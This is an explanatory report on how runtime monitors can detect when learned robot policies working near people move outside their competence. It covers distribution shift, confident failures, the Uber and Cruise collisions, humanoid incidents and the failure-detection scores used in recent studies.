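# How robots working near people can detect that they are outside their competence

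## Robot policies and the limits of their competence

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings, and often an instruction in words, into movements. Engineers used to write these programs by hand, for machines behind factory fences. Many newer policies are neural networks that learn from recorded examples, and developers are gradually bringing them to homes, shops and offices, where people stand within the robot's reach. A learned policy usually works in conditions that resemble its training examples. In other conditions it may fail, and an onlooker may get no warning, because the robot can move as steadily and decisively when it fails as when it succeeds.

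A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a policy as it acts and raises an alarm when the policy seems to be moving outside its competence, that is, when it may no longer be able to do a given task acceptably in the current conditions. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that robots will need such components even with larger training sets, because everyday surroundings vary endlessly and will eventually produce a situation that the policy handles badly. Designers cannot easily predict these situations because they often cannot tell whether a robot is still within the range of its training data, or whether the data in that part of the range were dense enough to support reliable behaviour.

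### How a policy learns and acts

The usual way to teach a robot to handle objects is behavioural cloning. A human operator steers the robot through a task many times, and the recordings pair each observation (camera images, joint positions) with the action the operator took next. Training adjusts a neural network, called the policy, until it gives the operator's actions a high probability. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) expresses this objective as finding the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a_t | o_t) over all recorded pairs, where o_t is the observation at step t and a_t is the action. The formula has no term for finishing the task or keeping clear of people, so the policy learns these only to the extent that the demonstrations contain them.

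Behavioural cloning also has the well-known weakness that small errors compound. An error takes the arm to a position the operator never visited, so the next observation is a little less like the training data and the next action is likely to be a little worse. This continues until the policy cannot recover.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned about objects and words from images and text on the web, and train it further on robot recordings. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent VLAs have three to seven billion parameters. Their size makes them slow to run. For example, a well-known VLA called π0 needs 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card to compute its output, while the robot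 can take a command as often as every 20 milliseconds.

VLAs for handling objects therefore output a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. At each planning step the policy produces H actions, the robot carries out the first h, and the policy plans again from a fresh observation, typically several times a second. Chunks also raise success rates, for reasons that are still under study. Lazzati and colleagues tested three common explanations, including that chunks keep movements consistent over time, and found them insufficient. Across 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did as well as one that executed whole chunks. Chunks have a drawback near people, because the robot acts on an observation that grows older with every action. If a hand enters the robot's path while a chunk is running, it will not affect the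 policy's output until the next planning step.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from start to success, failure or timeout. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) count a rollout as a failure if the policy does not complete the task within a fixed number of steps, and Agia's definition is similar. Neither definition includes harm, so a robot that knocks a person's wrist while delivering a cup still counts as successful.

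### How conditions can shift

A distribution shift occurs when a policy receives data from a different source than its training data. Inputs are called in distribution if they resemble the training data and out of distribution (OOD) if they don't. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that OOD has no generally accepted precise definition and that authors often leave theirs implicit. They add that every household is a shift for a robot arm in the home, since clothes, pots and pans differ from one family to the next.

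A robot arm that has learned in a laboratory to pick up a cup and hand it to a person may face different conditions in a real kitchen. The scene may differ because the tablecloth is patterned, the cup is glass, or someone has nudged the camera. The instruction may differ if the person asks for "my tea" instead of a cup. The arm may start from an unusual position, for example, still folded after its last job. The person may also be sitting, whereas the demonstrators stood, or may reach out a second later than they did.

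Some of these shifts reduce performance much more than others. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered seven features of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, one at a time. A VLA called OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of the unaltered tasks. Its success rate fell to 92.4% with new background textures, 59.7% with a moved camera, and 37.2% with a new starting pose of the arm.

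Fei and colleagues found that a robot policy still succeeded 81.5% of the time when they reworded the instruction, because the words hardly affected its actions. On one group of tasks, deleting the instruction left success almost unchanged. When they named a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup used in training, success fell almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry out the original task. A policy like that, asked for the glass beside the cup, might well hand over the cup.

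Newer policies are more robust, but not all to the same changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 scores 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% over the 10,030 altered versions, and is still weakest with new starting poses, at 60.77%. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 87.8% over the altered versions and 96.2% with new starting poses, but only 60.9% with a moved camera. New starting poses badly degraded OpenVLA-OFT's performance but barely affect this later policy, so a list of dangerous conditions drawn up for one policy does not necessarily apply to another.

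LIBERO contains no people. The clearest numbers on a shift in human behaviour come from *When Will You Hand It Over?* (Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated humanoid learned to take a parcel from a simulated giver. The giver learned alongside the robot and always began its offer at once. When the researchers delayed the same giver by one second and changed nothing else, success fell from 95% to 6%, and in a second training run from 87% to 34%. The robot had learned where and when the parcel would arrive. With the late giver, its hand met the parcel 30 cm from the intended spot, with the fingers already 42% closed, and formed a stable grasp in 13% of attempts instead of 99%. This robot receives objects, whereas the kitchen arm gives them, and no human took part, but any person might be one second late.

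### Novelty is not incompetence

A robot policy can succeed or fail on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A monitor that only detects unfamiliar inputs will therefore miss some failures and flag some inputs that the policy can handle.

An early experiment shows that a robot can be familiar with a place without being competent there. *Robotic self-assessment of competence* (Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx, 2020) used camera images from a robot driving through an office building to find people. The robot detected people well in the corridors, where they stood upright and in plain view, but missed them in a laboratory room, where they sat behind desks and chairs. When it covered the route again, both places were familiar to it, but it was competent only in the corridors.

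| | The robot succeeds | The robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | It finds people standing in a corridor it has visited before | It misses people behind desks in a laboratory room it has visited before |
| Unfamiliar conditions | It completes a tabletop task although the background has a new texture | It misses the parcel because the giver starts a second late |

In the office example, "familiar" means that the robot had been in the room before, which is not quite the same as the room resembling the training data. But policies also fail when conditions do resemble the training data. ABot-M0, for example, failed in 13 of 500 rollouts on the unaltered LIBERO "Spatial" tasks. The general reason, according to Sinha and colleagues, is that a finite training set covers rare inputs poorly, so a model may do badly on them even when the test conditions come from exactly the same source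 as the training data. They therefore separate the question of whether the data have shifted from that of where a particular model is competent, which they call its domain of competence.

Competence also depends on both the policy and the task, and training can change its limits. Khoshnazar and colleagues trained their robot further with givers who waited a random time of up to one second. Success with the one-second delay rose to 93.5% and 89% in the two runs. With givers who started later than any in its training, the robot still succeeded 77% and 55.5% of the time. A late start that is outside one policy's competence can therefore be within another's.

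A monitor that reacts only to novelty makes both kinds of error shown in the off-diagonal cells of the table. If one had stopped OpenVLA-OFT at every new background, about 92 of every 100 stops would have been false alarms, interrupting rollouts that would have succeeded. A home robot with such a monitor would stop working when someone changed the tablecloth. The more dangerous error is a miss, in which the robot fails under familiar conditions and the monitor raises no alarm because it detects nothing new.

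Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, concluded that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. In their image experiments, ranking monitors by how well they detected novelty did not reveal which one was best at detecting errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built this into a scheme for systems that land aircraft by camera. The scheme distinguishes the conditions the designers intended the system for, the inputs that resemble the training data, and the inputs on which the model is accurate enough. By the same scheme, a kitchen arm meant for indoor use has left its intended conditions if it is on a terrace, whether or not it could manage the handover there.

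Novelty can still be useful evidence that a policy will fail. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 2.9% of unaltered tasks and 62.8% of those with a new starting pose, so an alarm on unusual poses would have correctly predicted failure more often than not. How well novelty predicts failure depends on what is new and which policy is running, and neither effect is obvious in advance.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

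A robot could also check how uncertain its policy is. Uncertainty has two sources, epistemic and aleatoric, and only the epistemic kind is a reason for alarm. It comes from a lack of knowledge, because the training data include little about the present situation, and more relevant data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variety in the data and would remain even with more examples.

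Demonstrations vary because there is often more than one good way to do a task. Suppose the person's left arm rests on the table between the cup and their outstretched right hand. Half the demonstrators carried the cup past the arm 10 cm to its left, and half 10 cm to its right. A well-trained policy will produce both routes when sampled many times from the same observation. The samples then have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and their average runs through the person's arm, although every sample is a good plan. Römer and colleagues conclude that the overall spread of a policy's proposed actions is a poor indicator of whether the policy is likely to fail. They instead check whether the samples form tight clusters, one for each sensible option.

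How often this matters in practice is unclear. Lazzati and colleagues saw little sign of such separate options in the policies they trained, and they consider them rare in policies of that type. The answer probably depends on the task and on how differently the demonstrators behaved.

A policy can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers often assign high probability to wrong answers on out-of-distribution inputs. When a policy's samples all agree, it may have learned the situation well, or it may be repeating a learned behavior that no longer fits.

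### What a monitor consists of

A working monitor needs a score, a threshold and a fallback. The score is a number, computed at each step, that should rise as the policy moves outside the situations it can handle. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches the threshold, which designers can set from held-out examples, for instance by conformal prediction. The fallback is what the robot then does instead of its task.

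Burghouts and colleagues had all three in simple form in 2020. Their program turned each camera image into a list of numbers and measured the distance D to the most similar place in the robot's memory. It then calculated the probability that the place was known, exp(−D²/S²). They used a large collection of photographs of places to set the constant S so that a typical pair of nearest neighbours, such as a park and a forest, scored 0.5. At twice that distance the probability is only about 0.06. Low values of this score, rather than high ones, signal trouble. If the score was below a preset threshold, the robot asked a human whether it was competent there and stored the answer. Otherwise, it reused the answer stored for the most similar place.

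The design distinguishes "known" from "competent". It relies on someone outside to say what counts as doing the task well, because the robot cannot define competence by itself. The demonstration used only one recorded route, with no count of false alarms or misses.

Asking for help works for a robot that can wait for an answer. Sinha and colleagues stress that a robot must always choose an action, even when its monitor detects that a learned component is unreliable, so engineers have to design the monitor and the fallback together. Their example is a delivery drone that should land when its vision fails, but not on a busy road. A robot arm holding hot tea over someone's lap has much the same problem. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, list the usual fallbacks as a fail-safe mode, a human operator, or a simpler, safe system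 that can do less.

Many robots that work near people also use a human movement model, which forecasts where a person's body will be over the next moments so that the robot can keep clear. This model may also be learned, and it can operate outside its competence, so it needs monitoring too. The survey by Rahman and colleagues includes early monitors for programs that estimate a person's pose from an image. One of these monitors checks whether the estimated body shape lines up with the picture. This tests only the current pose, and a forecast can be wrong even when that pose is right.

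A robot's own behaviour can also make its predictions of others' reactions wrong. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that flies slowly and cautiously while its engineers record how others react to it. If it later flies aggressively, those reactions change and its predictions become dangerously inaccurate. Similarly, people who sat calmly beside a robot arm when it moved slowly may flinch when it speeds up.

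In the kitchen, the policy and the forecast of the person's movement can fail separately. The arm may carry a familiar cup along a familiar route while the person leans forward to catch a falling spoon, which the forecast did not predict. A monitor that checks only how the policy handles the cup may well raise no alarm as the person's head moves into the arm's path.

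## How harm follows when a policy carries on in a wrong configuration

When a robot fails at its task, the result is often harmless, such as a cup left on the table. A person is injured only if a moving arm, a closing gripper, a load or the robot's own weight reaches them, and the robot often makes the injury worse by carrying on after contact.

The configuration is the situation in which a policy acts, made up of the robot's body, the scene and the person. It can be wrong because the body is in a pose the robot never trained in, because the robot's estimate of the scene or the task's current stage is inaccurate, or because the policy relies on a false assumption about the person. Any of these problems could lead the kitchen arm from the previous section to injure someone.

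### Three wrong configurations

Suppose the arm starts with its elbow folded out to one side, a pose that no demonstrator used. The cup is in its usual place, so the policy outputs its usual reach. That movement normally swings the elbow through empty air, but from this pose it swings the elbow into the face of the person sitting beside the arm. If the gripper still reaches the cup, the rollout counts as a success.

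A humanoid can also fall on whoever is next to it. If someone bumps it into a lean that its balance policy wasn't trained on, its next step may be too short, letting the lean grow until it falls. Wear can cause a similar mismatch gradually. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose ageing actuators make its learned model of its own motion dangerously inaccurate.

If a policy misidentifies the stage of a task, the robot can drop its load. In a handover, the arm should release the cup once the person has a firm hold of it, but a hand gripping a cup and a hand merely touching it look much the same to a camera. If the policy responds to a touch as it would to a grip, it opens the gripper and the tea spills into the person's lap. If the policy misidentifies objects in the scene, the robot can also clamp a hand, for instance by closing the gripper on fingers that the policy has not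 distinguished from the handle. Sinha and colleagues describe how such errors can arise when an arm learns to identify cooking items by the kitchen behind them and then fails with a pan on a sofa.

Clamping gets worse if the policy carries on. Many policies output target positions, and a simpler controller drives the motors with a force that grows with the distance between the arm and its target. If this force is 10 newtons per centimetre, a hand that blocks the arm 2 cm short of its target is pressed with 20 newtons. If the policy keeps moving the target until the gap is 15 cm, the force reaches 150 newtons, unless a separate limit caps it.

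The third kind of error concerns how the person moves. In every demonstration, the person may have sat still until the cup arrived, while the real person leans forward for a biscuit. An arm that moves at half a metre per second and acts on an image 0.4 seconds old has travelled 20 cm since the camera took that image, so it can hit the person's head at full carrying speed before the policy receives any image of the movement. A separate model of human movement may help, but its predictions can also be wrong.

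### Why the policy does not slow down by itself

People tend to slow down when they are unsure of what they are doing. A policy trained by behavioural cloning copies its demonstrators' speed, so it slows down only where they did, and it has no examples of caution from situations they never encountered.

Small errors also compound. Let ε be the probability that a policy slips at any one step while it is still close to the demonstrations, and let T be the number of steps in a rollout. If slips had no after-effects, the expected number of bad steps would be εT. In the worst case, a slip at step t takes the robot somewhere no demonstrator went and makes the remaining T − t steps bad as well, so the expected total grows to roughly εT²/2. With one slip per thousand steps and a rollout of 500 steps, the average is half a bad step if slips have no after-effects and more than 100 in the worst case.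 Real policies can do much better than the worst case, especially if their demonstrations include recoveries from mistakes.

A policy network is a fixed series of calculations that produces an action from any image of the right size, even a black image from a covered camera, unless its designers have added a way to withhold the action. Many policies also scale their outputs to the range of movements in the training data, so the action produced from a meaningless image can look ordinary.

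A policy may appear no less certain in unfamiliar conditions. Some policies compute a score for each possible action and convert the scores into probabilities. If there are two actions and their scores differ by d, the preferred one gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This depends only on the gap between the scores, not on how closely the input resembles the training data. An unfamiliar image may contain an unusually strong version of some feature that favours one action. If that widens the gap from 2 to 20, the probability rises from 0.88 to more than 0.999999.

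Engineers can calibrate a model by adjusting the confidence it outputs to match how often it is right, but Sinha and colleagues note that this match is hard to maintain once conditions shift. Other policies generate movements from random noise and may not output a probability. Repeated samples from such a policy can still all be the same wrong movement.

### Confident failure

A confident failure is one in which the policy's actions stay steady and decisive, with no sign of uncertainty. An engineer has to choose a measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of the sampled actions or the disagreement between consecutive action chunks. A failure is confident by that measure if the value stays within the range seen in successful rollouts at every step until the rollout fails. For example, an arm that reaches smoothly for the wrong glass and hands it over has failed confidently, but one that hovers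 and twitches between two glasses has not.

During the same failure, a policy can appear confident by one measure but not by another. The camera images or the network's internal activity may be unusual even when the actions are not, so a monitor can measure those instead. The definition also covers only failure at the task, not harm to a person.

### The Uber collision in Tempe

Two collisions involving automated cars were recorded in much more detail than most robot injuries. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the system's recordings.

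The system gave each detected object a label, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", and predicted its path from the label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled the woman as a pedestrian.

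| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
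| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but whenever the system changed her label, it stopped using her earlier movement to predict her path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency.

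The system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator to intervene. After that second, the system could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The car, which had already slowed a little as it approached a planned right turn, hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

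If the system had predicted correctly earlier, the car would have had enough room to stop. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. A simple calculation that ignores brake delays gives a stopping distance of roughly 42 metres within the system's normal braking limits.

Judged by the car's movements, this was a confident failure. The car stayed between 44 and 45 mph while the label changed repeatedly, and the system reported no sensor or system failure. The changing labels were signs of trouble, but the recordings show no response to them. The road was familiar, since Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

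The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When Uber's system was driving, it disabled Volvo's automatic braking, partly because the radars of the two systems used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

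### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024), which ran the taxi, released a law firm's investigation of the case along with a technical analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent.

A human driver in a Nissan struck the woman first, at about 21.7 mph, as she crossed against the signal. The Cruise car was in the next lane, travelling at 17.6 mph. Its neural-network prediction model had forecast paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the system did not account for that possible collision when it planned the car's own route. The Nissan threw her into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her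 at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had started braking by the moment she landed. It judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

The dragging had a different cause. The collision detector used the positions of tracked objects just before the impact to work out which side of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the system classified a frontal impact as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the system did not accept the spot as a stopping place.

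The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the first contact and set off again less than a tenth of a second later. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). At 3.8 seconds, her body was resisting the car's motion strongly enough to trigger the traction control. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the other wheels' that the system registered a fault and began an immediate stop. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after it first touched her.

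The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The system detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped about four seconds after setting off again, because its malfunction monitor picked up a mismatch in the wheels. Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and not driven on without checking.

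Pulling over added to the danger here, although it is a sensible response to many collisions because it takes the car out of traffic. In other situations, even stopping can cause harm.

### Humanoids at public shows

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Urumqi, in north-west China. The organisers said the boy had no serious injuries. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and describes its routine as preprogrammed. The G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg), and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, according to figures quoted by Prada (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. That article's subheading says engineers described the robot as working "as intended", but the text names no engineer.

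The Russian state outlet RT en Español (2026) reported in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* the parents' complaint that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. The robot could still have been running a preprogrammed routine, which an operator could start by remote control. The news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek, 2026) reported in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* that the show had no rigid barrier and that many children were watching up close.

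None of these accounts establishes whether the robot sensed people at all. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, comments that humanoids of this type are still poor at detecting and avoiding sudden changes around them, but this is a general remark, not a finding about the robot in Urumqi. If the robot was replaying a fixed routine without sensing people, it would have made the same kick with nobody there. The evidence therefore does not support calling the incident an out-of-distribution failure. A barrier could have prevented the injury, but a monitor that checks whether a policy's inputs are familiar might have had no inputs to check.

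On 12 November 2025, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang and knocked out four of her teeth. *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], 2026) reports that local authorities said staff had misjudged the safe distance while testing the robot for a show that had not yet opened. The museum also said that the operator had made an error with the controls.

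China Newsweek reported that in February 2026 a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall suddenly left its preset path during a show in Chengdu, moved towards the crowd and knocked down an elderly person, who suffered bruising. This sounds like a control failure, but the magazine gave no technical cause, and a worn part, an operator's mistake or a faulty policy could all produce the same movement.

### What so few cases can show about learned policies

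The two car investigations show in detail how a wrong estimate can lead to an injury while a machine operates as designed. But both cars had separate software for perception, prediction and planning, with explicit rules about how to respond. Investigators could trace the Tempe prediction errors to a rule that discarded an object's history, and the dragging in San Francisco to a wrong impact location. A VLA that turns images directly into actions may have no such identifiable step, so a similar error could be harder to find afterwards. Cruise removed some technical details from the published analysis, including some of the collision detector's inputs, to protect business information.

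These cases are weak evidence of how often such injuries happen. The San Francisco collision was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. The press reports on humanoids give no comparable figure for hours of operation, and the press is more likely to cover incidents that someone filmed. Videos can also be misleading. *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (新黄河 [New Yellow River], 2026) reported that a widely shared clip of a Unitree robot "out of control" and hitting people in China was a performance staged by an Indonesian marketing team.

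None of these sources attributes an injury to a learned object-handling policy operating in conditions unlike its training data. The evidence that such policies fail in these conditions comes from experiments, mostly without people present, and how such a failure would lead to an injury is inferred from how robots move. To confirm this in a real case, investigators would need a record of the policy's inputs and outputs at each step. Uber and Cruise had detailed recordings of this kind from their cars, but none of the reports on the humanoid incidents cites one.

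## Scoring how unfamiliar the robot's observations are

A monitor can check the policy's observations as well as its actions for signs of trouble. Each time the policy plans, the monitor compares the current observation with the training data and computes a score that should rise as the two diverge. Developers can build this score from demonstrations and successful rollouts alone, which is useful because failures are expensive to record and can be dangerous near people.

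### Why the score uses features and not pixels

A colour image of 480 by 640 pixels consists of 921,600 numbers, usually between 0 and 255. An obvious way to compare two images is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a cloud dims the kitchen and lowers every number by 10, the distance between the images before and after is 10 × √921,600 = 9,600. If a hand reaches into the picture instead and changes 1% of the numbers by 60 each, the distance is 60 × √9,216 = 5,760, which is smaller than for the cloud.

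Monitors therefore usually work on features, the shorter list of numbers that the policy's network computes from an image before choosing an action. Training shapes the features to help predict the operator's actions, so they should depend more on where the cup is than on the light. The policy computes them anyway, so the monitor adds little computation. But the features may contain little information about anything that never affected the operator's actions.

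### Distance to the training data

One method groups the training features into clusters and measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest cluster. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested a version that first compresses the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the compressed features into 64 groups. If f(o) stands for the features of observation o, P for the compression and c_k for the centre of group k, the score is

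score(o) = min over k of ‖P f(o) − c_k‖

Clusters suit tasks with distinct stages, since reaching for a cup and handing it over produce different features. But the formula treats a distance of 1 the same in every direction, even if the training data vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another.

The Mahalanobis distance D corrects for this. It uses the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together:

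D² = (f(o) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(o) − μ)

Suppose a policy has only two features, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes D² = (x² + y² − 1.8xy) / 0.19. For an observation at (2, 2), D² is 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2, so D is about 2.1. For one at (2, −2), D² is 15.2 / 0.19 = 80, so D is about 8.9. Both points are 2.8 from the mean in ordinary distance, but (2, −2) gets a higher score because one feature is high while the other is low, which almost never happened in training.

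The average of D² over the training data equals the number of features, so a value of 80 is extreme with two features but ordinary with a hundred. The score therefore means little until someone sets a threshold for it.

### Prediction error and likelihood

Random network distillation uses two neural networks. One of them, g, has random weights that never change. Training adjusts the other, h, to reproduce g's output on the training examples. The score for a new input x is the remaining error:

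score(x) = ‖g(x) − h(x)‖²

The output of g has no meaning in itself. The method works because h was trained to imitate g only on familiar inputs, so its error is usually larger on unfamiliar ones, though this is not guaranteed. Römer and colleagues use the technique in their monitor FIPER, along with a measure of the policy's actions.

A density model estimates how likely an observation is under the distribution of the training data. One type, a normalizing flow, learns a reversible transformation T that converts this complicated distribution into a standard bell curve. The log-likelihood is

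log p(x) = log p_Z(T(x)) + log |det ∂T/∂x|

where p_Z is the bell curve and the last term corrects for how much T stretches or squeezes the space around x. For instance, if a single feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, T(x) is (x − 5) / 2. A value of 6 becomes 0.5 and a value of 13 becomes 4, which makes 13 about 2,600 times less likely than 6.

The correction term is hard to compute when there are many features, so Xu and colleagues introduced a score, logpZO, that leaves it out and uses only ‖T(f(o))‖², the squared distance from the centre of the bell curve. In the example, the score is 0.25 for the value 6 and 16 for the value 13.

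### Detecting failures without examples of failure

Xu and colleagues, mainly at the Toyota Research Institute, built a framework called FAIL-Detect and used it to compare nine scores that need only successful examples, including clustering, random network distillation and logpZO. They tested the scores on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square on a peg, and raised the camera by 10 cm partway through some rollouts. They also ran tests on a pair of real Franka arms, which folded a red towel and cleaned up a spill. The unfamiliar conditions in these tests included a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones.

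The researchers measured accuracy as the average of two shares, the failures that raised an alarm and the successes that did not, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy averaged about 75% in simulation and 74% on hardware when the best unfamiliarity score was used for each setting. A developer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Across both this accuracy measure and a weighted version, logpZO came first in 10 of 16 simulated comparisons, random network distillation in 4 and clusters in none. The hardware results were less clear, with logpZO first in 5 of 12 comparisons, and they came from 50 rollouts, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

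Computing logpZO took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card. A competing method that samples 256 action chunks at every step took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow to run on the real robots.

### Following the objects instead of the whole image

Features of a whole image mix the cup with the tablecloth and everything else in view. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RC-NF*, describe a monitor that follows only the objects the task involves. A program called SAM2 outlines these objects in the video, and the monitor samples points inside the outlines. A normalizing flow then estimates how likely the recent movement of the points is, given the instruction and the state of the arm and gripper. The score is the negative log-likelihood which, apart from a constant, is

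score = ½‖z − μ_task‖² − log |det ∂z/∂x|

Here x is the set of points, z is the flow's output and μ_task is a centre that depends on the instruction. The same movement can therefore score as normal for one instruction and abnormal for another.

Zhou and colleagues trained RC-NF on 50 demonstrations of each of ten LIBERO tasks and tested it on three faults: the gripper staying open when it should have closed, the object slipping out, and the arm heading for the wrong compartment. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random moment after the fault scores higher than a random moment before it. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5.

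| Monitor | Gripper open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5, queried once a second | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Without the robot's own state, RC-NF's result for the open gripper fell to 0.63, because an object that has not been picked up normally lies still. The simulator supplied the object points in these tests, so the results exclude any errors SAM2 might make in a cluttered kitchen.

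On a real Franka arm, RC-NF detected anomalies within 100 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. When a drawer closed before the arm could put a ball into it, the monitor paused the movement and triggered replanning. Without the monitor, the VLA π0 continued the movement and failed. Zhou and colleagues present such cases as demonstrations and give no false-alarm rate for the real arm.

### Adding a check on the planned movements

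In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combine a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the policy keeps changing its plan. They tested the combination on two VLAs, π0.5 (3.6 billion parameters) and X-VLA (0.9 billion).

Both VLAs build each action chunk from random noise, so their features vary between runs even when the image is the same. VLA-FAIL avoids this by computing the features from one fixed noise sample. It uses the network's last layer, which has 1,024 features for each action in the chunk. The monitor computes a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk and takes the largest D² as its score.

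The other detector uses the overlap between chunks. π0.5 plans 20 actions and typically carries out 10 before it plans again, so each new chunk covers 10 steps that the old one had also planned. The detector averages the difference between the two planned gripper positions over these steps and the three directions of space. In each direction, it divides the difference by the range of positions in the new plan. A disagreement of 2 cm thus counts as 0.1 during a 20 cm movement and 0.5 during a careful 4 cm one. If r_t is this relative disagreement at planning step t, the score is

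s_t = 0.9 s_(t−1) + 0.1 r_t

The smoothing prevents a single sensible change of plan from triggering an alarm, but it also delays alarms for real problems. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either detector reaches its threshold.

The researchers trained both VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of six real tasks, including stacking blocks, putting red cubes in a drawer and moving a carrot between toy pans. They then tested familiar layouts and altered but still solvable ones. With thresholds from 20 successful rollouts per task, the two detectors caught very different shares of the failures:

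| Policy and task | Caught by feature distance | Caught by plan disagreement | Caught by either | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, drawer | 96% | 40% | 96% | 7% |
| X-VLA, blocks | 7% | 47% | 52% | 0% |
| π0.5, drawer | 61% | 50% | 69% | 33% |
| π0.5, toy kitchen | 1% | 89% | 89% | 12% |
| π0.5, toy mixer | 24% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

Plan disagreement works well when a failing robot moves jerkily. Feature distance tends to do better when the policy repeats the same failed movement or makes a default movement that does not fit the scene, because successive plans may then agree perfectly. Some of the low figures may be due to the thresholds, since one odd rollout among 20 can raise a threshold a lot.

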